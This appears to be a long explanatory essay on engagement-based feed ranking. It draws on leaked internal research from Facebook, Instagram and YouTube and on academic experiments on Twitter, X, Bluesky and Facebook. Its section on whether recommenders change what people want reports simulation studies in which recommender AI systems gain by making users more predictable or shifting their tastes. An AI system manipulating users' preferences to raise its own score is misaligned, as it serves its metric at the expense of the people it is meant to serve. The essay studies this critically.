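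Facebook also changed how it scored comments and reshares. Until the autumn of 2020, a single-character comment earned 15 points, which people exploited to push posts up the feed. Facebook stopped counting these comments, along with deleted ones. Earlier that year, it had cut the value of a reshare from as much as 30 points to 1.5, while comments kept their high value. Narayanan suspects that the reshare cut backfired too, because it gave posts that provoke comments a larger advantage over everything else, but he had no documents late enough to check.

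The invented posts are consistent with this. With "angry" weighted at zero, "love" at two and significant comments still at 30, post A scores 340 and post B scores 780. The angry faces had contributed only 100 of B's original 880 points.

Some weights had little to do with how meaningful an interaction was. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook repeatedly set very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. The weight on live video could go as high as 600 times, and the company capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Facebook also set no limit on a post's total score. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few scored as much as a billion. Facebook usually penalized a post it considered harmful by halving its score, but half a billion was still enough to reach the top of the feed.

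In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking the feed, told the Journal that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

### The return to video

Facebook began to retreat from MSI for some users within months of the launch. In April 2018 staff found that the metric was "hurting" the number of people in India who used Facebook each day on Android phones, and that they could make up the loss by relying less on MSI and recommending more video. By the end of September, Facebook was using a "more balanced strategy" of MSI and video in 11 countries. In early 2019 ranking staff decided that MSI was "no longer an effective tactic" for increasing the number of visits, and that ranking public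 content worked better. Metz found all this in the November 2019 note, along with a statement that MSI had improved most of the company's measures in 2018. Facebook was judging its new objective by how often people came back, and was ready to replace it when that stopped rising.

The larger change came after 2020. Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues published several internal documents on "in-feed recommendations", which are posts from accounts the user does not follow, in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*. One document dates from April 2021. That autumn, the finance chief, Dave Wehner, told investors that capital spending would rise from about $19 billion in 2021 to between $29 billion and $34 billion in 2022. AI was a large factor, and the company expected it to improve its recommendations, "including in-feed and video", according to MarketBeat's transcript.

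Narayanan attributes the shift at Facebook and Instagram to the success of TikTok, which chooses videos mostly by predicted interest and gives little weight to whom a user follows. When Instagram moved in this direction, its users objected so strongly that it reversed some of the changes. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) reports that news did not regain its earlier prominence.

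A multiplier for how close two users are has little effect in a feed of strangers' videos. Most people who watch a video do not comment on it, so a system that recommends video has to learn mainly from whether they keep watching, much as YouTube's did. Zuckerberg had told investors in January 2018 that video would keep growing, but that someone who watches a video without starting a conversation about it is "not building a relationship".

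## What did the companies' own researchers find?

By the summer of 2018, about six months after Facebook launched meaningful social interactions (MSI), its data scientists were finding problems with it. In repeated surveys, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. Over the following years, researchers at Facebook, its subsidiary Instagram and YouTube studied how their products affected politics, body image, mood and sleep. They wrote for colleagues, and the public learned of their work through leaks, interviews and lawsuits. One large source is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that lawyers for US school districts filed in November 2025 against Google, TikTok, Snap and Meta (formerly Facebook).

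Some of this research is about ranking, such as what happens when a feed promotes posts that attract comments. Much more of it is about the effects of using an app, such as whether people feel worse after spending time on Instagram. Those effects may not come from ranking, because an app full of flattering photographs might make people unhappy in whatever order it showed them.

### Outrage and reshares on Facebook

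In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain about MSI. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while the company's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching anyone. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change, so he had an interest in blaming it. But Facebook's data scientists cited his complaints in a memo warning of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news, according to Hagey and Horwitz.

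Political parties told Facebook much the same, according to an internal report by two researchers in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative, and attributed this to the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

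This is interview evidence, and the 80% is one unnamed party's estimate of its own behavior. Parties also have an obvious reason to blame an algorithm. Still, several parties in different countries described the same incentive, as did a publisher with no stake in their politics. Hagey and Horwitz also cite Constella Intelligence, a digital risk firm, which found that the share of insults and threats on Facebook pages about Spanish public affairs rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in the fall of 2017. This figure is less helpful because the period began before MSI launched and the clashes themselves could explain the rise.

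Facebook's data scientists had more direct evidence about reshares. They found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent" among them, and in April 2019 one of them proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. The team later tested weakening downstream MSI, the boost for posts likely to provoke reactions as people reshared them. Early tests on civic and health posts showed that this helped reduce the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz do not say by how much, but the tests changed only one part of the ranking, which makes them better evidence against the formula than complaints. Facebook partly removed downstream MSI in 2020, after these tests.

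An experiment that academics and Meta ran around the 2020 US election supports the data scientists' account. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds substantially reduced the material they saw from untrustworthy sources, and also reduced clicks and reactions, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

MSI also did some of what Facebook had promised. One memo reported that posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances, and that users found them more meaningful. The data scientists therefore objected less to favoring friends than to the weight the formula gave to comments and reshares. They judged that the harm from this weighting outweighed the benefits.

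Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied to the Journal: "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out, correctly, that some partisan divisions in American society had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. But the researchers had made the narrower claim that the formula rewarded divisive posts and that publishers and parties were responding to the reward. The company added, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*, that engaging with friends and family was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Backstrom, Facebook's head of ranking, came closer to answering the researchers when he told the Journal that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, and that Facebook employed an integrity team to limit the damage.

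### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* that the company's engineers and data scientists then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, and tested a version of the feed that demoted those posts.

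People in the test saw less objectionable material, but they also opened Facebook less often, which the company counts as a fall in "sessions". The team wrote in its summary that the results "were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". It then ran a second experiment that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, in which users saw more objectionable posts than in the first but sessions and time spent did not fall.

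These experiments are unusually informative because both measures came from users. People judged certain posts to be bad for the world, but opened Facebook more often when the feed did not suppress them. The objection to these posts therefore can't be dismissed as an outsider's taste. Facebook was weighing its users' stated opinions against their visits, and it limited how much it suppressed the posts because of the effect on visits.

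The ratings are hard to interpret because a user could call a post bad for the world if it is false or cruel, but also if it accurately reports a massacre or praises a politician they dislike. Roose and colleagues give no sample size for the survey and no figure for the fall in sessions, so readers cannot tell how much use Facebook was protecting. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, said Facebook never changed the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent. His statement is compatible with the team's account, since a fall in sessions can be decisive without being the only consideration.

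Facebook did accept a stronger measure for a short time. A few days after the 2020 election, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were going viral, and he agreed to give more weight to "news ecosystem quality", an internal score for publishers. This made CNN and NPR more visible and hyperpartisan pages less visible. At a staff meeting the following week, employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for integrity, said the changes were always meant to be temporary.

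Such changes faced obstacles besides engagement. Staff had also built a model to demote "hate bait", posts that stay within the rules but provoke many hateful comments. Facebook restricted it to groups after its policy team found that applying it to pages would mainly affect right-wing publishers, according to two people who knew of the discussions. Rosen disputed this, and said that using it on pages could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments and let hostile users reduce a page's reach by spamming it.

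### What teenagers told Instagram

The best-known internal finding comes from a slide made in 2019: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The Wall Street Journal reported it in September 2021. Raychoudhury (2021), in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, replied for Facebook, as its head of research, that the slide's headline left out an important qualification. The one in three were girls who had already said they were struggling with body image, not all teenage girls. Instagram had asked people whether they were having various problems, and asked those who were whether the app made each problem better or worse. Raychoudhury gave figures for the girls' answers:

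| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No effect | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | about 13% |

Body image was the only one of the 12 problems on the slide for which more girls chose "worse" than "better".

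The sample was also much smaller than the survey's overall size suggests. The plaintiffs put the whole survey at 22,410 users, but Instagram assigned people at random to different questions, and fewer than 150 teenage girls, spread across six countries, answered the ones on body image. Facebook pointed this out in its notes on *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. With 150 answers, the usual margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with anything from 25% to 40%. Even the ten-point gap between girls who felt worse and girls who felt better could be due to chance.

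A second study of teenagers who used Instagram included a survey of 1,296 in the United States and 1,309 in Britain, as well as focus groups of 40 who had struggled with problems such as low self-esteem. Researchers asked the survey respondents about their feelings in the past month and whether any had started on the app. Of those who had felt unattractive, 41% said the feeling had started on Instagram, as did 24% of those who had felt they were not good enough and 10% of those who had felt sad or depressed.

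Much of the public argument about this study was over which denominator to use. The Journal reported that among teenagers who had had suicidal thoughts, 6% of Americans and 13% of Britons traced them to Instagram. Raychoudhury replied that this was about 1% of everyone surveyed. The plaintiffs stress that one in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves, while Raychoudhury emphasized that eight in ten American teenagers said it made them feel better or had no effect. The figures are consistent and neither side's choice is dishonest, but the two sides' figures give very different impressions when read separately.

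The more serious weakness is that the teenagers judged the cause themselves. To say whether Instagram makes you lonelier, you have to know how lonely you would be without it. Facebook noted in its annotations that it had surveyed only Instagram users and that the methods were unsuitable for studying causes. This is correct, but it counts equally against Raychoudhury's statement that the research "shows that Instagram helps many teens", because teenagers' reports that the app eased their sadness are no more reliable than their reports that it worsened their body image.

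Larger surveys suggest that the underlying worry was common. In a survey of more than 50,000 people, 48% of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with others' on Instagram, and 34% felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect. These results make it hard to dismiss the subject because of one small sample, but they don't show what caused the comparisons or the pressure.

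In May 2021, before the leak, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the research he had seen suggested the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was likely "quite small" (The Wall Street Journal, 2021). He later said that some problems were not necessarily widespread but might have a huge impact on the people who had them. Instagram's first response, *Using research to improve your experience*, called the research on social media and well-being mixed. Facebook also said it had used the findings to improve the app, for example by adding guides on well-being.

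Facebook then gave Congress both sets of slides with its annotations, which angered some of the researchers who had done the work. In messages quoted in the plaintiffs' brief, one complained that the company was "making us sound incompetent". Another understood why the company had to rebut the causal claim in public, but asked why it found it so hard "to take responsibility" internally for bad experiences that it could do more to limit.

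Neither study provides much evidence about ranking. The teenagers were describing Instagram as a whole, including their friends' photographs, the number of likes and the time they spent on it. Also, no group used a version with a different objective.

### Problematic use and Project Mercury

Facebook's researchers also studied whether people could control their use. In 2018 they surveyed 20,000 US users about "problematic use" and matched the answers to a month of their activity. They classed 3.1% as severe cases and 55% as mild ones, and sent the results to Zuckerberg and to Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer. The company published only the 3.1% and called it an upper bound. In 2019 the researchers revised the questions and surveyed 42,000 people in several countries. This time they classed 12.5% as problematic users, meaning that these people lacked control over their use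 or felt guilty about it very often or all the time, and that it also harmed their sleep, relationships, parenting or productivity. The plaintiffs say Meta never published that result. The two figures don't show a trend because both the questions and the countries had changed, but publishing the second would have given the public a less comforting picture.

Surveys like these cannot show whether Facebook makes people unhappy or whether unhappy people use it more. Late in 2019, Facebook designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, to find out. It planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, and to compare them with people who carried on as usual. The research firm Nielsen would help run the experiment, and the team would combine surveys with records of what people did on the apps and on their phones. Staff thought the design was better than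 those in published research.

The project got as far as pilot tests. According to slides from September 2020, participants who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others. Meta then ended the project, saying that bad press about the company had biased participants' answers.

Some staff were unconvinced. The plaintiffs quote Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, asking whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage. One employee wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another worried that if bad results leaked, Meta would look like a tobacco company that had hidden its research. When the plaintiffs' account became public in November 2025, Stone said Meta had stopped the study because its method was flawed. In social media posts quoted by Legal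 Reader, he wrote that only people who already thought Facebook was bad for them had felt better after quitting. He said the pilot was meant to test whether the team could overcome such expectations, and that it could not.

Stone's objection is reasonable. In a drug trial, a placebo keeps patients from knowing whether they are getting the treatment, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit. Their expectations could account for some or all of the improvement, but the objection shows only that this is possible, and it applies to every experiment of this type, including the published ones. Fixing the design would have been a natural response, and the team had already planned a longer study. The plaintiffs' account doesn't give the number of participants or the size of any effect, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the pilot was. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of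 Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) noted at the time that the underlying documents were not public and that Meta had asked the court to strike them.

The plaintiffs also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked the company whether it could determine if increased use of its platform by teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered no. The pilot only weakly supports this accusation, because the plaintiffs do not say that any participants were teenage girls. Meta's answer is harder to reconcile with the fact that it had matched surveys to users' activity in 2018.

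The main difficulty with using Project Mercury as evidence about objectives is that it could not separate the effect of ranking from the other effects of leaving Facebook, and this would have been true even if Meta had finished it. People who leave lose the ranking, but they also lose their friends' news, the arguments, the notifications and the advertisements, and they get back the hours they spent there. If they feel better, any of these changes could be the reason.

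### Warnings at YouTube

Bloomberg's 2019 investigation, carried by the Daily Herald, relied on more than 20 current and former employees of YouTube and Google. According to The Week's *YouTube ignored warnings about toxic content as it pursued higher engagement*, they said scores of people had raised concerns about false and inflammatory videos and had been told not to "rock the boat". Some wanted YouTube to stop recommending videos that fell just short of hate speech. 9to5Google's *Bloomberg* recounts that others wanted to track how popular such videos were. One person who had worked for Susan Wojcicki, YouTube's chief executive, recalled that she would "never put her fingers on the scale".

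These are mostly anonymous recollections from people whose proposals had often been rejected. YouTube would not make Wojcicki available for an interview. Gizmodo's *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well* quotes a spokesperson who disputed Bloomberg's account and said that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". That could be true on average even if some extreme videos did very well. YouTube's own results also count against this defense. Recommended views of borderline videos fell sharply during 2019, which implies that the recommender had been generating many such views until then.

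The documents from the school districts' lawsuit deal mainly with how long people watch. MLex's *YouTube 'stickiness' result of interactive nature of platform, internal presentation says* (2025) summarizes a presentation on digital video and well-being. In it, YouTube staff said that some people start watching to manage their mood quickly and end up watching too much, and they attributed the platform's "stickiness" to its interactive nature. The plaintiffs also quote literature reviews from 2018, in which staff noted published research linking on-demand video to binge-watching and procrastination. These reviews matter in a lawsuit about what the company knew because they show what its employees had read, but they are not new evidence that YouTube caused harm.

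In *Double Rainbow*, a presentation they began in 2018 and revised for years, YouTube employees estimated from a user survey that 10% of users aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for two hours a day, and 5% for three. They wrote that YouTube "is designed around increasing users' engagement, not maintaining user's intention". Staff also found that the share of watch time coming from autoplay, which starts another video when one ends, doubled at night. Watch time keeps accumulating after a viewer falls asleep, so it can include video that nobody is watching, though the plaintiffs do not say how often this happened. In 2021 YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17.

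The most relevant work on ranking came from Project VIBE, short for "Volume Impacts Well Being", which YouTube staff presented in August 2022. Outside experts had told the company that some videos are harmless one at a time but harmful in quantity, such as those that encourage teenagers to compare their bodies with others'. Staff found that someone watching a video high in social comparison had a 45% chance of seeing two similar videos recommended beside it. The experts thought three or more in a session were too many. YouTube built software to identify these videos and spread them out, first in the suggestions beside a video and then, in late 2023, in Shorts. The protection covered only logged-in users who had given a teenager's age.

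YouTube did not test whether this helped. Jessica DiVento Dzuban, then its global head of mental health, expected that teenagers without the protection would be at greater risk, and wrote that an A/B test was therefore "likely unethical". Her expectation was a hypothesis, and acting on it without waiting for proof is defensible, but the plaintiffs treat it as close to an admission that YouTube had endangered children for a decade. Without a test, the company knows how often its system grouped such videos together but not how the grouping affected viewers. Google did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the plaintiffs' allegations, which also covered Meta, TikTok and Snapchat.

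### How the evidence reached the public

Outsiders have seen only part of the companies' research, and most of what they have seen was chosen by people who wanted to show harm. Haugen copied documents that concerned her, and the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted sentences that help their case. Stone called the lawyers' quotations "cherry-picked". Section 230, a US law, generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the school districts also have a legal reason to blame design choices such as ranking.

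The selection of evidence began inside the companies. Raychoudhury explained that Instagram's slides highlighted the worst results because their purpose was to find things to fix. Many of the most quotable lines in the brief, such as an Instagram employee's remark that "IG is a drug", come from chat messages, which can be sincere without being research findings. But Meta and YouTube also chose what to withhold, and Meta kept both the 12.5% result and the Mercury pilot private, though both were unfavorable. No count of all the tests is available. If Facebook ran fifty experiments on ranking and harmful content, it would matter a great deal whether five or forty-five of them showed a problem.

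### Which findings isolate the objective?

To isolate the effect of an objective, a company has to change what the ranking rewards, keep the rest of the product the same, compare otherwise similar users and measure something besides engagement. The tests of downstream MSI come closest to this, and they show that one part of Facebook's objective spread false civic and health posts. The "bad for the world" experiments added a competing consideration to the objective rather than replacing it, and revealed a conflict between the two. The evidence from YouTube's reduction in borderline recommendations is weaker because it is a before-and-after comparison, though the fall was large and quick.

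Other documents in the plaintiffs' brief offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In one, Meta staff wrote that changing from a chronological feed to a ranked one made people spend 40% more time in the app each day, which shows that the ranking worked as intended. In another, they wrote that ranking models cause "integrity regressions" by making unsuitable material more common. A third reports that bullying, self-harm and violent content were each more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. An employee thought that "optimizing for sessions just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". This may be right, but teenagers also follow different accounts and have different friends, and the prevalence figures alone cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the ranking.

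A document about launch decisions also shows that Meta allowed a change to its ranking algorithm to worsen a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, but by only 0.1% for users in general. The looser limit let teenagers' safety decline further before a change failed the test, though it might reflect noisier measurements in a smaller group.

The ranking experiments described here measured what people saw or how much they used the product. None measured whether a different objective made anyone feel better. The evidence about depression, anxiety, loneliness and body image comes from surveys of users and from a pilot in which people left Facebook altogether.

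## Does maximizing engagement give people what they want?

A company that ranks posts by engagement relies on revealed preference, the economic assumption that people's choices show what they want. If it holds, longer sessions mean happier users, and maximizing engagement serves them well. But people also choose things they would rather not choose. A party guest may eat a whole bowl of chips while hoping the host will take it away, and a host who sees only the empty bowl will refill it.

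### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) turns the party example into a mathematical model. The company in the model aims only to make its users happy, not to make a profit, but it can observe only what they do.

Each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self, and views items one after another. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it wants to continue. Every item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The impulsive self considers only the current item. With probability p the item tempts it, and the user then moves on to the next one whether or not the reflective self has had enough. For a user who visits, the averages are:

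items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the items after that, which cost the user time and give nothing back. Here are some invented feeds, with v = 2 and W = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
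| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More tempting again | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Too tempting | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both raise viewing from five items to eight, but one makes the user better off and the other worse off. The company cannot tell which from the length of the session. If it keeps making the feed more tempting, viewing rises to ten items, at which point the visit is worth nothing to the user. In the last row, a visit would run to 14 items and leave the user worse off by 4, so the reflective self stays away. The company sees engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Return visits would give it little warning, because this user keeps coming back as long as a visit is worth anything.

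Temptation is not always bad in the model. If more tempting items are also more enjoyable, engagement and value can rise together at first and then diverge. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore conclude that the meaning of engagement depends on the content, and that a company needs other evidence alongside engagement, such as surveys, to find out what kind of content it has.

The model also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, an assumption that is as much philosophical as psychological. Someone who watches silly videos after a hard day may not be making a mistake.

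### Can a recommender change what people want?

A recommender might also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve either by learning more about its users or by making them more predictable. For example, if a news site drives moderate readers away, the remaining readers may be easier to predict.

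Krueger and colleagues tested this in a toy simulation of news recommendation. One group of recommenders learned in the ordinary way. In the other, an outer process repeatedly compared 20 recommenders and replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The second group became accurate sooner, and its simulated users' interests also drifted faster and further. Companies select in a similar way when they launch whichever version does best in tests. However, the researchers built the drift into the simulation by assuming that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic. They showed that selection can exploit such an effect, but they didn't show that the effect is large in real life.

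Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that plan for long-term engagement. Such a system has an incentive to move users toward tastes for which there is plenty of content, or toward strong tastes, since people with strong tastes engage more. In their simulation, a long-term recommender pushed users' preferences toward a single point, and one that optimized only for the next click did the same to a lesser degree. On their measure of unwanted change, the long-term system was 35% worse than the short-term one.

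YouTube's current ranking system adds up reward over a user's future activity, so the incentive could apply to it, though the system learns from only a few days of data. No one knows whether the incentive has affected any deployed recommender. Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and little direct evidence has appeared since. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, a 2024 thesis, cites a 2014 study in which people who received film recommendations saw a narrowing range of films over time. The people who took the recommendations reported good experiences. The narrowing could mean that their tastes had changed or that the system had learned what they already liked.

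A recent experiment on a working platform shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) examines a temporary content-moderation campaign that changed how users behaved. The recommender learned from the new behavior and rearranged their feeds, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. A short disturbance can therefore have lasting effects through a recommender. But the change in the recommender's estimate of each user does not establish that users wanted different things, and the platform had not been trying to raise engagement.

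### What users see

Evidence about what engagement ranking promotes is much better. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter with 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. Because the comparison tweets came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, the audit could separate the effects of ranking from those of following angry people.

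The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. The ranked tweets were 0.24 SD more partisan than the recent ones and 0.24 SD more hostile to the reader's political opponents. They expressed 0.47 SD more anger, and 0.75 SD more among political tweets alone. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would put the average ranked tweet above about two-thirds of the recent ones. Milli and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-4, rate the tweets, and the results were much the same.

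*Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American partisans each used one of three feeds: one ranked posts by engagement, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to users with extreme political views. The engagement feed amplified moralized, emotional and toxic political posts. The third feed reduced this without spoiling people's experience of the platform, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026).

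Brady's team wrote its own engagement ranking, so the experiment isolates the effect of the objective better than an audit of a commercial feed, which contains many other rules. But the experiment is also somewhat artificial. The plan was for participants to open new, anonymous accounts, and a referee quoted in Nature's *Peer Review File* objected that these would lack the friends, relatives and colleagues who make up much of ordinary social media.

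Facebook's ranking had more mixed effects. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the normal one. About 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram took part (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023) reported that people with the chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and that on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Facebook's ranking therefore increased uncivil content, as Twitter's did, but reduced content from untrustworthy sources. Engagement alone may not explain that reduction, since Facebook also demoted some material it considered harmful.

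#### The dispute over emergency measures

The normal feed that served as the experiment's standard of comparison changed partway through. The experiment ran from September 24 to December 23. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Some of these changes temporarily reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news.

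Guess and colleagues found that untrustworthy content made up a 40.9% smaller share of the normal feed than of the chronological one. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. They argued that the emergency measures could account for much of Guess and colleagues' result.

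A rough calculation suggests how much the emergency measures could have changed the result. Suppose the chronological feed had 100 untrustworthy items and the normal feed had 59. If the measures had removed 24% of the untrustworthy items from the normal feed, it would have had about 78 without them (59/0.76). Facebook's ordinary ranking would then still have shown fewer untrustworthy items than chronological order, but 22% fewer instead of 41%. This is only an illustration, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the emergency measures did not cover the whole experiment. Bagchi and colleagues also acknowledged that a surge in election rumors could have affected the 24% figure.

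Guess and colleagues had said in the original article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That general caution is fair, but readers could not tell from it that the system had changed during the study. The change seriously weakens the experiment as evidence that Facebook's everyday algorithm limits misinformation. It matters less to the finding that the ranking made feeds less civil, since the emergency measures would presumably have made them more civil.

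The feed has also changed since 2020. González-Bailón and Lazer, who worked on a related study from the same project, noted in a letter to *Science* that Facebook has since added content chosen purely by algorithm.

#### YouTube and the "rabbit hole"

Milli and colleagues note that studies found YouTube users often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites. This suggests that much of the audience was looking for such material, whereas critics had often claimed that YouTube's recommendations led people to it step by step. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, who ran a large experiment on X, also conclude that research on YouTube's algorithm has found little evidence of "filter bubbles", in which people see only views like their own.

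These findings are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, but it may still be true of the recommender in earlier years. YouTube sharply reduced recommended views of borderline videos in 2019, and an audit covers only the system in use when researchers collected the data. Subscriptions are also an imperfect measure of independent choice, since a viewer may subscribe to a channel that the recommender first suggested.

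### How users feel, and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues asked participants how each tweet made them feel. They had expected Twitter's ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that contented users come back. Instead, it strengthened every emotion they measured: anger by 0.27 SD, happiness and anxiety by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD.

Participants also said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, they slightly preferred the ranked tweets to the latest ones, by 0.06 SD, but they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the latest political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political tweets, time spent and stated wishes therefore conflicted, much as they do in the two-selves model.

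Milli and colleagues built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they valued most. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Readers saw less hostility toward their own side but about as much toward their opponents. Giving people what they say they want could therefore make their feeds more one-sided. The researchers avoided most of this problem by breaking ties between equally valued tweets in favor of the less hostile one. They had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might get a different result.

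In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested alternatives for much longer. They gave 9,386 Americans a browser extension that altered their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months around the 2024 election. Some people kept the platforms' own ranking, and the rest received one of five replacements. Two promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted toxic posts. Another two replaced political posts, one with posts that should appeal to both parties and the other with posts that defied political stereotypes. The fifth added news from reliable outlets.

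Averaged across the five replacements, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X was trying to maximize time spent, its own ranking did not do this very well, at least on desktop computers, where the extension worked. An alternative feed therefore does not necessarily reduce engagement.

However, users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, by 0.038 SD. Most of the decline came from the added news and the posts that defied stereotypes, which brought in material from accounts people did not follow. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones caused no significant decline. Stray and colleagues also found no effect on well-being. These results don't suggest that users would be much happier if companies replaced engagement with a more wholesome objective.

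Experiments in which people stop using social media altogether have given stronger signs of regret. Kleinberg and colleagues cite studies by Tromholt and by Allcott and colleagues in which people induced to quit appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier. The two-selves model can explain why someone would lose nothing by quitting, since a highly tempting feed is worth almost nothing to its user, but not why someone would gain. In the model, the reflective self correctly predicts the value of a visit and stays away if that value is negative. Real people may misjudge the value or return out of habit. Like Meta's Project Mercury, though, these experiments cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

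### What users believe

Most of the experiments on belief measured affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. The results conflict on whether ranking affects this gap.

Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, thought earlier experiments had been too indirect. A chronological feed changes hundreds of things at once, and only some of them are likely to affect how people feel about their opponents. They therefore used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved only those up or down. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested X's ranking as a whole, with 4,965 American users in the summer of 2023. The main results on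 affective polarization were:

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Length | Effect on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order on Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's ranking turned on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down on X | 10 days | Gap 2.1 points smaller |
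| Stray and colleagues | Five alternatives on three platforms | 6 months | Gap 1.5 points smaller |

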